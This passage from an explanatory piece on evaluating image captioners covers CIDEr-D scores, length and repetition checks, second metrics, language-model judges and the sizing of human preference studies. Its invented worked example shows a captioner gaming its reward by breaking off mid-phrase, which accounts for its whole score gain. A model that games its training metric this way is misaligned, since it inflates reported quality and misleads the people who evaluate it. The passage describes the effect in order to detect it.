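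**Broken endings.** In this invented example, the test set has 5,000 images. The new captioner breaks off mid-phrase on 2,000 of them, and the old one never does. The table gives average CIDEr-D scores for those 2,000 images and for the other 3,000.

| Images | Old captioner | New captioner | New captioner, fragments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 where the new caption is complete | 131.0 | 131.0 | 131.0 |
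| 2,000 where the new caption breaks off | 123.5 | 128.5 | 123.5 |
| All 5,000 | 128.0 | 130.0 | 128.0 |

Unfinished sentences add five points to the new captioner's score on 40% of the images, which accounts for its whole two-point gain. Splitting the images into groups also shows that the new captioner is no better on the images where it finishes its sentences.

The length factor may account for some of the five points, as with the cleaned scores. Retraining the new captioner with the end token in the reward, preferably with several random seeds, would make the comparison fairer.

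A change in caption length, whether in the average or elsewhere in the distribution, is a reason to check for gaming but doesn't prove it. PAGER (Hu et al.) found that training lengthened captions from an average of 257 tokens to 412, and people still preferred the new captions. Comparing only captions of similar length helps to show whether the new captioner is better or just writes more.

**Repetition.** Counts of repeated words also depend on length, since a longer text has more chances to repeat itself. PAGER therefore compared two sentences from the last quarter of each caption, using the same images before and after training. The wording had become slightly less varied, which matched raters' remarks about formulaic phrases. For short captions, the earlier counts of distinct words and captions indicate roughly how large a drop to expect from ordinary CIDEr training. A captioner that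 produces random words would easily pass this check, so the check is useful only alongside a test of accuracy.

Captions should also be scored with a second metric that works differently from the first, which rules out using BLEU or ROUGE-L to check CIDEr-D. In Kasai and colleagues' ratings, CIDEr had a correlation of only 0.11 with recall when human captions were included. CLIPScore, which is based on CLIP, had 0.28 but was weaker than CIDEr on precision, so using both covers more than using either alone.

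A language model as judge brings different risks. *CapProbe* (2026) points out that judges can score inconsistently between runs, and that similar models often wrote the reference captions, which makes the evaluation circular. Even two unlike metrics can both mislead. Without its language reward, BalCapRL improved on both claims and questions but lost badly on preference.

The final check is a blind comparison by human judges. Human judgments have contradicted the metrics from early on. In 2015, Devlin and colleagues set a BLEU record on COCO by combining two kinds of captioner, but found that the gain didn't carry over to human judgments.

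A human comparison needs enough votes to distinguish a real preference from chance. If people prefer the new captions 55% of the time, that takes about 400 independent votes, ignoring ties. Several votes on the same image aren't independent, and in the PAGER study, five volunteers cast 500 votes on only 100 images. PAGER's 77.8% share of first places against two rivals is still high enough to distinguish from chance, but a 55% share in a two-way test might not be.

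Raters also need separate questions about accuracy, coverage and fluency, since an overall preference can reflect length. Fluency is harder to judge than how well a caption describes the image, so a study of fluency needs more raters per caption. *VELA* (2025) compared individual raters' scores for long captions with its dataset's human ratings on two test sets. Kendall's τ, again multiplied by 100, was 55.1 and 48.7 for how well a caption described the image, but 28.1 and 23.4 for fluency.

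*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026) has people correct video captions instead of only rating them. The corrections show whether a captioner invents things or leaves them out, which a single score can hide. Correcting a caption takes longer than voting on it, but it shows when a new captioner has exchanged one kind of error for another.
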